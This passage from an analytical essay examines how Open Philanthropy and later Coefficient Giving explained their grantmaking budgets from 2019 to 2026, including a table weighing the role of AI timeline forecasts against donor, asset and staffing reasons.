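Her other main reason was that she expected more philanthropists to enter the field and wanted organisations to be ready to use their money well. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so she considered money received now more valuable than money arriving in two years. Coefficient Giving was also sharply increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026, and the expected arrival of new donors can explain that more easily than AI timelines can.

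The argument about donors is hard to test because an outsider who knew only the news about donors could not have predicted which way the budget would move. Grantmakers cited the loss of a large donor as a reason to give more in 2023, and the expected arrival of donors as a reason to give more in 2026. These reasons are compatible, since a donor's departure leaves good projects unfunded today, and a donor's future arrival means money is scarcer now than it will be later.

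Coefficient Giving said staff time was still the main limit on its spending in 2026. Some of the growth therefore came from shorter investigations and fewer approvals, which let each grantmaker handle more grants. A funder can make those changes whatever it believes about AI, but shorter AI timelines gave Coefficient Giving a reason to hurry.

### How far to trust the explanations

The statements line up as follows:

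| Statement | Role of the forecasts | Reasons given for the level of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2019 | Planned as a test of a key belief | Priorities too uncertain for major growth |
| Karnofsky, 2020 | "Crucial" for dividing capital | Still working on priorities |
| Open Philanthropy, December 2020 | None stated | Staff time and available projects |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Relevant to future priorities | None specific to AI |
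| Karnofsky and Berger, May 2022 | Listed as research | General plan to expand |
| Berger, May 2023 | Takeoff report listed as research | Available projects, fall in assets |
| Berger, March 2024 | None stated | Assets, FTX, interest in AI, AI progress, staffing |
| Berger, March 2025 | Only the 2016 forecast quoted | Hiring, disappointing past results |
| Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | No report named | Shorter timelines, expected donors, staff time |

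The forecasts have a clear role only in the statements made before their publication. Those statements record what Karnofsky intended, which may not be what happened. The later statements explain decisions already made, and people tend to make their past decisions sound more orderly than they were. Berger's admissions that his staff hired too slowly and spent too little are more credible than most such explanations, because they reflect badly on the organisation he ran.

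Grantmakers' silence about the reports is weaker evidence. An annual review covers a dozen programmes in a few pages and rarely explains any one programme's budget. Staff may also leave out a belief they have all shared for years because they don't think it needs defending.

In 2023, critics began to accuse Open Philanthropy of undue influence over AI policy. This gave it another reason to say less about speculative forecasts after that, because an estimate of how much computation evolution used is harder to defend to a sceptical reader than revenue figures or new laws. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that hostile scrutiny had made the organisation more risk-averse, and that a large funder had a harder time explaining itself in public than the groups it supported.

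Karnofsky had called AI forecasts crucial for dividing Open Philanthropy's capital between longtermist and other causes. The first timeline reports were ready in 2020, but Open Philanthropy did not reopen that division until it began a review of its priorities in late 2022. Berger said it did so because longtermist projects could now use more money and because the donors had lost almost half of their assets.
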